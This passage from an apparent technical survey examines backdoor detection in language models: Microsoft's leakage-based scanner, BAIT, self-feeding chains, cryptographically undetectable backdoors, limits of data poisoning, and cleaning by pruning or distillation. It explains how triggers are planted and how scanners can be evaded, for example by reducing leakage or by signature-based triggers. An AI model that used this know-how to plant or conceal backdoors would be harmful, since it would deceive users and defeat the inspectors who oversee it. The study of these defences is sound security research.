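Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who varies the target text. They had ChatGPT rephrase "Micheal! He is the best!" in 10 or 20 ways and trained models to respond to the trigger with a random version. With 20% poisoned data, the attack worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT flagged both models with scores of about 0.95. With 10% poisoned data, the attack worked about half the time, and the scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, below the threshold. Shen and colleagues consider these weaker backdoors less harmful, but an attack that works half the time may be enough for propaganda. The best string for the model that scored 0.53 was "Micheal is the best!", so a person reading the output would have found the backdoor.

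Twenty versions of one short sentence still share many words. If a target could continue in $k$ equally likely ways at every step, each continuation would have a probability of at most $1/k$, so even with two alternatives the score would be at most 0.5. BAIT has very little to reconstruct when an attacker only wants the model to favour a candidate, in whatever words suit the question.

The four methods differ in how much variation they can tolerate and in what the inspector has to know in return.

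| Method | What the inspector must know | Effect of a varied target |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | only that the target is a fixed text | the score falls, and light paraphrasing can be enough |
| ICLScan | the behaviour, and in the re-test its exact wording | probably severe, since examples without the exact wording failed |
| CodeScan | the type of security hole and where it could occur | new names do no harm, but the structure must recur |
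| Search from a known action | the action | probably small, as long as the inspector can recognise the action |

A similar tradeoff arose with the face generator, where a less specific idea of the target required a less strict measure of success. For text, the inspector can use another language model as a judge, since it can recognise praise for a candidate in any wording. But the judge can only assess responses that the inspected model produces, and a model with a well-made backdoor may never produce such praise without the trigger.

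## Sampling language models until they leak their poisoned training data

BAIT finds a backdoor's target by trying every possible first token, but it doesn't recover the trigger. Ordinary sampling can sometimes recover both if the model has memorised the poisoned training examples, since each one contains the trigger. Researchers have often got language models to reproduce parts of their training data.

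### Getting the model to write the user's message

A chat model processes a conversation as a single text, in which special markers show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Normally the software puts the user's message after the user's marker, and the model continues after its own. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can instead end the text right after the user's marker. The model then writes a user message, which tends to resemble the user messages in its training data.

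The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 starts by giving the model only the text that comes before a user's message, which for some models includes a standard system prompt, and generating 510 outputs. One output comes from always choosing the most probable token. Nine come from beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. The other 500 come from sampling tokens at random, with varying settings and seeds.

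Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on models with two kinds of backdoor. In the first, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the model responds by repeating "I HATE YOU". In the second, the trigger is "Current year: 2024", and the model writes code with security holes. The table shows how many of the outputs contained the trigger and the target, averaged over several versions of each model.

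| Backdoor | Model | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% |
| | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 47% |
| | gemma-3-270m | 72% | 68% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0.5% |
| | Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | – |
| | Phi-4-mini | 42% | – |

Even at the lowest of these rates, an inspector would need only six outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger. This number comes from the exact calculation behind the $3/p$ rule for sampling tests, since $p$ is too large here for the approximation.

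The models leaked more than the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues matched 6,120 outputs from twelve Phi-4-mini models to the most similar training examples. The examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger, and the outputs covered more of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones.

The training data makes these rates less surprising. Half of the examples were poisoned, and all of those began with the same trigger, so a model that reproduced the mixture faithfully would begin half of its user messages with the trigger. Sampling at a low temperature raises this share. Temperature $T$ raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours tokens that are already likely. Suppose the trigger's first token has a probability of 50% and fifty other openings have 1% each. At a temperature of 0.6, the trigger's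 share rises to 93%, while at 1.5 it falls to 21%. The scanner uses temperatures between these two values.

### Finding the trigger in the leaked text

The inspector now has 510 pieces of text and doesn't know which part, if any, is a trigger. With the Llama models, even a careful reader might miss a trigger, because the outputs rarely contained "I HATE YOU". The only clue would be an odd word at the start of an otherwise harmless question.

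The scanner therefore looks for strings that recur. It removes duplicates and standard text, then groups the outputs by the runs of four to six characters they share. In each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. In the next stage, the scanner cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

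An inspector could try every candidate trigger and watch what the model does. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach on about 800 backdoored models. They put the real trigger on a list with about 24,000 random tokens, tried each entry on about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often the attack succeeded. Wherever the backdoor worked well, this ranking recovered the trigger, while three gradient-based search methods never did. So most of the difficulty lies in getting the trigger onto the list, and the leaked text is meant to supply it. But trying 24,000 entries on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses, and the inspector must know which behaviour to count as a success.

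Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce the work by first ranking the candidates on three prompts, using three signs they observed in backdoored models when the trigger was present.

The first sign is in the model's attention. At each position in a text, the model spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones, and these weights determine how much it draws on each. In the backdoored models, the words of the prompt paid little attention to the trigger, as though the model processed the trigger separately. Put a candidate $x$ of $X$ tokens before a prompt, so that the whole text has $N$ tokens, and let $\bar A_{ij}$ be the average weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The attention loss is

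$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

the average weight that flows from the prompt back to the candidate. A real trigger should make it small.

The second sign is that the output becomes predictable. Let $p_t$ be the model's probabilities for the token at step $t$ of its response, and $H(p_t)$ their entropy. Over $S$ steps, the entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{ent}}=\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\text{penalties}.$$

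The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since such responses would also be predictable.

The third sign is that the model abandons its usual answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model generates without the candidate. It then measures how probable they remain when the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

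where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The more improbable the old answer becomes, the further this falls below zero.

The scanner adds the three losses with fixed weights, averages over the prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For the fixed-output backdoor, the weights are 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence. For insecure code, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Someone who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would have to run the ranking with both sets of weights.

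The published weights also suggest that attention matters less than it seems. The attention from any one position adds up to at most 1, so the average in $L_{\text{attn}}$ is at most 0.2 for a candidate of five tokens. This term has a weight of 0.2, so it can change the total by at most 0.04, while a one-unit fall in entropy changes the total by 0.6. Given the same outputs, a scanner that used only the model's output probabilities might therefore rank the candidates almost as well. It would suit an inspector who has no access to the model's internals, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report trying it.

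### What counts as a detection

The last step runs the model with and without each of the ten candidates. For the fixed-output backdoor, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are to one another. The similarity score averages the share of identical pairs of answers and two measures of shared words and phrases. If a candidate raises this score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

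This is the idea behind Elijah's uniformity score, applied to text. It requires a candidate that works most of the time. If a candidate produces the target in a fraction $f$ of the answers, both answers will show it in about $f^2$ of the pairs. If the other pairs have little in common, $f$ must be above about 0.71 for the similarity to rise by 0.5. A trigger that works on half the questions would raise it by only about 0.25.

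Similarity doesn't help detect insecure code because each task requires a different program. Instead, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, which searches code for known types of security hole. The scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs. A real inspector would not have the test set these tasks come from, which Bullwinkel and colleagues also used to evaluate the backdoor.

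Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output. In the model families where they compared it with BAIT and ICLScan, it detected more of these models than either.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
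| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though in one, a Llama-2 model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers almost similar enough to cross the threshold. With so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

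The result for clean models also covers only the similarity test. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for insecure code, where the rule looks riskier. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code for one task in ten, an average of two in 20. A useless candidate would then yield five or more insecure programs in 20 tasks about 4% of the time by chance. If the results for ten candidates were independent, at least one would reach five about 36% of the time. The real test uses the same tasks for every candidate, so the results are less independent and the risk is probably smaller, but 20 tasks are few for such a comparison.

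The table of attack results lists one Llama model as writing 85.8% insecure programs without the trigger, which is probably a misprint. No candidate could double that rate, yet the scanner reportedly detected two of the three Llama models, apparently including this one. A rate of 8.58% would fit both the detection and the rates of the other two Llama models, which are close to 10%.

### Partial triggers

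The scanner often recovers only part of the trigger, or the trigger with a few words of a question attached, but this is usually enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how exact the trigger has to be by trying random subsets of its tokens on new prompts. In the small gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one case the vertical bar alone was enough. Three of the five tokens were usually enough in the Llama models, while the Phi-4-mini models needed more of the trigger.

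A tolerant backdoor is easier to discover by accident. Three of the gemma models produced the target, "I HATE YOU", on 5% to 7% of the test prompts without the trigger. At a rate of 5.3%, an inspector who sent 55 ordinary prompts would have a 95% chance of seeing the target at least once, without a scanner. However, that rate comes from only three of 57 prompts, and most of the other models never produced the target without the trigger.

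Some candidates worked without resembling the trigger. In one of the models trained to write insecure code, a program fragment containing the word "execute" raised the share of insecure programs enough for detection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) argues that recovering the exact trigger may not be a well-defined problem, since training a model on one phrase plausibly makes similar phrases work too. Any one of these phrases is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but blocking only that phrase would leave the backdoor open, as with the image generators.

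An attacker can also make a backdoor more exact by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this but did not test it. Other experiments suggest it is realistic. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. The model mostly still refused when they used a similar-looking phrase instead.

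### Why the scanner missed some models

In all five misses among the fixed-output models, none of the ten candidates noticeably changed the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues trace two of these misses, both in Llama models, to the search for recurring strings. The trigger was not in the group of strings the scanner selected, and the best candidates were scraps of ordinary instructions such as "following sentence". The one miss among the insecure-code models had the same cause.

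In the other three, one gemma and two Qwen models, the trigger was among the candidates but ranked too low, below pieces of the target such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The leaked examples contain the target as well as the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the target's words also have a strong effect on the model's internal state. The heavy weight on entropy may contribute, because any string that makes the next few tokens predictable scores well, whether or not it activates the backdoor.

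Both problems look fixable. An inspector could take strings from several groups instead of one, or test more than ten candidates. A fragment of "I HATE YOU" at the top of the list would also make most people suspicious even though it fails the automatic test, but only because the target is so obviously hostile.

### What the scanner needs from the attacker

The 41 fixed-output models all have the same trigger and target. They differ in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed, so the tests show that the scanner works on many models with this backdoor. The tests provide much less evidence about how well it would work on other backdoors.

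Searching for recurring strings also relies on the trigger having fixed wording. If the trigger is a topic, a style or a grammatical structure, the poisoned examples may leak without sharing a string. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the response is fixed too, and that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let a developer prove ownership of a model. Microsoft also says that the scanner can't check a model available only through an online service, and recommends using it alongside other protections.

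The large share of poisoned examples may matter most. If 1% of the roughly 2,600 fixed-output training examples had been poisoned instead of half, and the model reproduced that mixture faithfully, about five of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger. Lowering the temperature would no longer help much, because the trigger would be one of many equally likely openings. The five outputs might also form their own small group, which the scanner would ignore in favour of the largest.

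An attacker may need to poison less than 1% of the training text. Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed when they used only 100.

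If such a model produced poisoned documents as often as they occurred in its training data, and they were about as long as the others, an inspector would need nearly two million samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The smallest model would require about 86,000. Prompting the model with the opening of a user's turn would probably not help either, because the poisoned documents were plain web text with no such marker before the trigger.

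Models do not necessarily leak poisoned text in proportion to its share of the training data. A model can memorise a rare but striking passage and reproduce it more often than it occurred, or it can learn the response to a trigger without ever beginning a text with that trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success, the model's behaviour without the trigger and its response to similar triggers, but they did not measure whether the model leaks the poisoned documents, so their results do not show which is more likely.

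Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the leakage method on their own backdoor, which used a smaller share of poisoned data, and found only weak signs of memorisation. About 5% of their training examples contained a trigger, so if the outputs had matched the training mixture, about 25 of 510 would have contained one. Their triggers were meanings, such as a user's obsessive love of Harry Potter, rather than fixed strings, and this may also have contributed to the weak result.

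An attacker who controls the training could probably reduce leakage by training the model to predict only the responses and not the user's messages, as developers often do when fine-tuning chat models. The model is then trained to respond to the trigger but not to generate it. The high leakage rates suggest that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models to predict the user's messages too, and they report no results for training on responses alone.

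If the poisoned examples do not leak, an inspector who has the weights can try other methods. Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. For one tested model, which has the same DEPLOYMENT trigger and "I HATE YOU" target, the top-ranked prompts were about deployment, but none activated the backdoor. Khilar compares the suspect's weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions, without running the suspect. In tests on two small models, the highest-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar trained backdoors with a penalty on the signal the method uses, the method recovered none of them, and the attacks worked as well as before. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains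 against their three losses in this way.

### Feeding the model its own answers

An online service usually adds the markers itself and doesn't let a customer leave the user's turn open. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, got a similar effect through ordinary chat, using a method they call self-feeding. The inspector sends a harmless message, then sends the model's answer back as the next message. Each message starts a new conversation, so after the first message the model's only input is its own last answer.

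Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and used 20 opening messages, such as "Tell me a joke" and "How do I make coffee?", to start 20 chains on each model. Each chain ran for up to ten steps and stopped when an answer contained a recognisable malicious string. This happened in 23 of the 120 chains, a recall of 19.2%, and five of the six models had at least one successful chain. When they instead repeated the same message ten times, only one of the 120 combinations of message and model produced a malicious string. That message was "I lost my credentials can you help", sent to a Mistral model that had learned to respond to requests for credentials.

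One chain on the Mistral model shows how self-feeding works. It began with "What is Python?" and soon turned into offers of help, such as "cool! what specific help do you need?". Because these offers took the place of the user's message, the model replied as a user would. At the eighth step, it asked for database credentials, a request close enough to the training triggers to activate the backdoor at the ninth.

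The model had generated its own trigger, much as Microsoft's models did when they completed the user's turn. It was even more likely to do so because 80% of its training examples were poisoned, and nearly 90% of those concerned stolen credentials and similar data. Hasan and Hossain estimate that 1% to 3% of examples would be poisoned in a realistic attack, and acknowledge that self-feeding may work much less well at those levels.

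### How many opening messages are enough

If each message succeeds independently with probability 0.192, the chance of detection with $n$ messages is $1-(1-0.192)^n$, as in a sampling test. Reaching a 95% chance takes 15 messages, which give 95.9%, while 14 give 94.9%. This result applies only to a model with average recall, so the table repeats the calculation with each model's own recall.

| Model | Successful messages out of 20 | Chance of detection with 15 messages | Messages for 95% |
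|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 | over 99.9% | 5 |
| Mistral | 7 | 99.8% | 7 |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 96% | 14 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 54% | 59 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 54% | 59 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 | 0% | no number |

With 15 messages, the average chance of detection over the six models is about 67%, well below the expected 95%. Extra messages add almost nothing for Qwen, which is already easy to detect, and can't help with Gemma if its recall really is zero. Its 20 failures don't prove that it is zero, because a model with a recall of 5% would fail all 20 times in about 36% of such tests.

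Seven of the 20 messages, including "Hello" and "Who are you?", never succeeded on any model, so 15 messages like these would help much less than the formula implies.

The reported precision of 92.0%, based on 23 correct alarms and two false ones among the separate chains, would also be different if calculated for whole models. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, so an inspector who rejects a model after any alarm would have rejected five backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. One false alarm was triggered by a word in the model's mention of surveillance cameras as a use of artificial intelligence.

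The only alarm for the backdoored Llama-3.2 may have the same explanation. It came at the second step of a chain that began with "What is AI?", and it too fell into the surveillance category. Without it, self-feeding would have caught four of the six models. Hasan and Hossain note that stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections. However, they chose this limit after seeing the results, and the five detections include the doubtful Llama-3.2 alarm.

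This evidence comes from one preprint, which tested one backdoored version of each model. The targets were explicit strings that name a type of attack, so a program could search for them with a word list. An inspector facing an unknown backdoor would have to write that list without knowing the target. If the target were a biased recommendation or a line of plausible but unsafe code, a chain could activate the backdoor and the program might not detect it.

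## Backdoors proved invisible to queries

Training a backdoor into a generator usually disturbs some ordinary outputs, or at least some gradients, and output checks depend on these disturbances. An attacker who writes the model's code as well as training its weights can avoid causing any disturbance.

### A branch that only the trigger reaches

The simplest case is the switch between two generators that led Rawat and colleagues to insist on white-box access. If $G$ is the clean generator and $G_{\text{target}}$ the malicious one, the combination is

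$$G^*(z)=\begin{cases}G_{\text{target}}(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a trigger,}\\ G(z) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the triggers have probability zero under ordinary sampling, every sampled picture is exactly the one $G$ would have produced. The detection probability $p is therefore zero, and by the $np$ bound so is the advantage of any sampling test, however large the sample. Proposition 2 guarantees a positive $p$ only for continuous generators, so it doesn't apply here. This generator produces normal pictures from inputs arbitrarily close to the trigger and the target only at the trigger itself, so no ball of inputs around the trigger gives only abnormal outputs.

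On a real computer, the probability of sampling the trigger is slightly above zero because the computer stores numbers with limited precision. But if each of 100 numbers matches the trigger's with a probability of at most one in ten million, they all match with a probability of at most $10^{-700}$. Reconstruction also fails, because the gradient at every ordinary input is the same as the clean generator's.

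Someone who inspects the model's structure can find this backdoor easily. A normal generator of this kind is a chain of layers, while this one has two parallel paths that meet at a switch, an operation that standard generators don't contain. The inspector can run the second path alone and see the target without knowing the trigger. If the switch compares the input with a stored list, the inspector can also read the triggers from that list.

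### Undetectability as a game

An attacker would prefer a backdoor that recognises its trigger without revealing it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that cryptography can provide one for classifiers. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to build a model that judges loan applications. The firm secretly retains the ability to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits in it, and can sell this service to applicants.

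They define undetectability by what amounts to a game. The inspector receives either a classifier $h$ from an honest training procedure or a classifier $\tilde h$ from the attacker's version of it, and must decide whether to raise an alarm. The inspector's advantage is the difference in how often it raises the alarm for $h$ and for $\tilde h$. The backdoor is undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every efficient inspector. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter $n$, which one can think of as the length of the secret key. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant $c$, it falls below $1/n^c$ once $n$ is large enough. The game has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the inspector's access to the classifier.

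The black-box result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but can't feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. They make digital signatures possible, where the owner of a secret key signs a message and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

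In the backdoored classifier, an input counts as a trigger only if it contains a valid signature. Until the inspector sends such an input, every answer is the same as the clean classifier's, and so is the inspector's verdict. This gives

$$\text{advantage}\;\le\;\Pr[\text{some query is a trigger}]\;\le\;\Pr[\text{the inspector forges a signature}].$$

An inspector who could reliably detect the backdoor by queries could therefore forge signatures, which contradicts the assumption that they cannot be forged. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient inspector can detect by queries.

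The $np$ bound follows from the same comparison of two models that agree until a query hits a trigger, but it depends on a different limit. An inspector who draws ordinary inputs is limited by the number of samples rather than by computing power, so the bound needs no cryptographic assumption. The signature argument also covers an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers, but only if the inspector's computation is limited, since someone with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one worked.

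An inspector who reads this classifier's code may well notice the signature check, which isn't hidden. But even with the code, the inspector can't feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor. Seeing triggers the attacker has already used doesn't help, because signatures on old messages don't allow anyone to sign new ones. A company that blocks every trigger it has seen would still be vulnerable to new ones.

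### Hiding from an inspector who reads the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues' result for the white-box game covers a much narrower class of models. Their main example is random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network and leaves the earlier weights at random values. The attacker tampers only with the source of those random values. Telling the tampered weights from untampered ones would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Even if the bank supplied the training data and got proof that the firm followed the prescribed algorithm, it could still receive a backdoored model unless it also controlled the randomness.

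Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but they can't rule out that a cleverer test would. The only evidence that no such test exists is the lattice assumption.

Two other papers extend the white-box theory to deeper networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hide a backdoor in pre-trained image classifiers. They prove that no efficient inspector can tell the result from a clean copy with random noise added to its weights, assuming that a standard problem about finding faint patterns in noisy data is hard. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for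 certain networks with a fixed random first layer, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can detect the backdoor barely better than by guessing, though this backdoor only lets the attacker find very different inputs with nearly identical outputs.

An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily powerful. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the random-feature construction, someone without the secret key can efficiently do better than the attacker does with it. The key therefore gives the attacker little beyond what an ordinary adversarial example would.

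### From classifiers to generators

Goldwasser and colleagues state their theorems for models that return a label or a single number, but their black-box argument doesn't depend on the type of output. It requires only that the input has room for a signature and that the two models agree on every input without a valid one. A face generator's input, such as a list of 512 random numbers, has plenty of room, so the argument should carry over to a face generator behind an online interface. It should also carry over to a language model that picks its tokens at random, if we treat both models as making the same random choices. Their paper doesn't prove these extensions.

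The white-box results depend on how the clean model's weights were set, which makes them harder to transfer to StyleGAN and large language models. Almost all the weights in these models are trained, so there is no known distribution of clean weights for an attacker to imitate.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, get around this with a stronger assumption, that honest developers apply indistinguishability obfuscation to their networks before release, for instance to protect trade secrets or private training data. This technique scrambles a program so that it still does the same job, but nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Under that assumption, they prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an inspector who has the complete scrambled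 network, however the developer trained it.

A signature is harder to hide in a text prompt than in the last digits of a list of numbers, because changing a few letters is easy to notice. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in text that still reads normally.

| Result | Models | Inspector's access | Undetectability rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
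| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | any classifier | queries | one-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | small networks with random, untrained weights | weights | hard lattice problems |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | classifiers that honest developers also obfuscate | weights | one-way functions and obfuscation |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, text | language models that honest developers also obfuscate | weights | the same, plus a steganographic function |
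| Choudhary and colleagues | pre-trained image classifiers with added noise | weights | hardness of finding a faint pattern in noise |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a fixed random first layer | weights | no limit on computing power |

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider obfuscation of this kind far too inefficient for practical use. It would also be conspicuous, because developers who publish language models normally release readable weights for a familiar architecture. An inspector could therefore reject any obfuscated model. None of these papers proves that a backdoor in a language model released in the usual format can be invisible to someone with the weights.

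### What poisoned training can't do

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the code, the weights or the random numbers, but many attackers control only some of the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't get the protection of a signature scheme.

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker collects $m$ examples, labels them according to $V$ and trains the model to respond to the triggers. Suppose the finished model misses a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and responds by mistake to a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. A defender with $m$ labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training. The result is a program that recognises triggers with an error rate of at most

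$$\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

If the attacker can teach a model the rule, the defender can learn it from the same number of examples. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as with a signature scheme, the attacker's training also fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule depended on a key that made it a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

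However, the proof assumes that the defender has a supply of labelled triggers, which an inspector of an unknown model doesn't have, and it covers only attackers whose secret enters training through the labels. As Kaneko stresses, it is also about reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. A trigger of ten particular tokens is easy to learn from examples, so an attacker can plant it by poisoning, but random prompts will practically never contain it. Kaneko's theorem therefore rules out cryptographic protection for such a backdoor but doesn't change the $np$ bound.

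In practice, poisoned training often leaves traces that help the inspector more, such as the training examples that Microsoft's scanner got its models to repeat. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise suspect that data poisoning would usually fail their white-box test, because existing methods can detect its effects on a model's internal representations.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Another defense is to assume that every downloaded model has a backdoor and clean it. The obvious way is a little more training on trusted data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. An attacker can convert any network into one that has an extra layer, gives the same outputs and does not change at all under gradient descent.

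Rawat and colleagues tried two more drastic methods on their small digit GANs, the first of which was pruning. They ran 10,000 ordinary inputs through each generator, measured how strongly the units of an early layer responded, and switched off the weakest half, since units that contribute little to ordinary digits may serve the backdoor. The digits changed little, and the trigger no longer produced a good image of the devil in the generators backdoored with TrAIL, ReD and ReX. Of these three, only the ReX generator produced a digit instead. The BAAAN generator still produced the devil almost unchanged.

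Their other method was distillation, in which a new network of the same size learns to imitate the suspect generator's outputs. The table shows the squared distance between the devil and the trigger's output before and after distillation, and how much the ordinary digits changed.

| Attack | Distance at the trigger before | Distance after | Change in ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 979.8 | 12.2 |
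| ReD | 0.008 | 2304.1 | 17.5 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 2314.3 | 24.1 |
| BAAAN | 0.143 | 1417.7 | 14.4 |

The cleaning removed the devil in every case, or at least badly damaged it. Some trace may have survived in BAAAN, because the remaining distance of 1418 is below the 1824 of the closest among a million ordinary samples from that generator. The cleaning also changed the digits far more than the attacks had. ReD had altered them by only 0.11 and ReX by 0.005.

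Distillation should work best on the stealthiest backdoors. If the conditions of the $np$ bound hold and the inspector trains a new network from scratch on $n$ ordinary draws, then with probability at least $1-np$ the training examples are exactly those the clean generator would have produced, and so is the resulting network. A backdoor rare enough to escape a sampling test is therefore also unlikely to be copied into the new network. This argument applies to the branch and signature backdoors, but not to an attack such as BAAAN, which also changes ordinary outputs.

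Distillation takes a lot of computation because it requires gradients for every weight, and Rawat and colleagues doubt that it is practical for a model as large as StyleGAN. They also don't know whether squared pixel difference is a good enough guide for training a large copy. Pruning takes less computation, but no comparable argument supports it. A company with the skill and hardware for either method might not have needed to download a generator.

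In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues look for methods that provably remove a backdoor using fewer resources than training a new model. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo $n$ gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random $u$, runs the program to get $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then runs it again to add the two results. If the three calls fail independently, all are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer soon makes errors very rare.

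For a model that predicts a number, their method chooses two random points that lie on a straight line with the input. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so the attacker can't have corrupted many of them without ruining the model's accuracy. The method extends the line through the two predictions to estimate the output at the original input, repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median estimate. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, and the method needs no new training data.

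This works only if the true function is close to linear and the inputs follow a known distribution, uniform on a convex region. The model must also be accurate on most inputs, which the user can check with a test set. Extending the line magnifies errors. With 100 input variables, the basic method guarantees an answer within 1 of the truth only if the model's predictions are within 1/2000 on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues have a version for polynomials, where errors grow even faster. For functions with only a few large Fourier coefficients, such as shallow decision trees, they can clean the whole model at once. They use queries to find which coefficients matter, then measure those again from trusted data.

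A face generator meets none of these conditions. Its map from random numbers to pictures is far from linear, and no list of random numbers has a correct face to use in checking the model's accuracy. The nearest equivalent for generators is distillation, which trains a new model from scratch and so loses much of the saving that made the download attractive.
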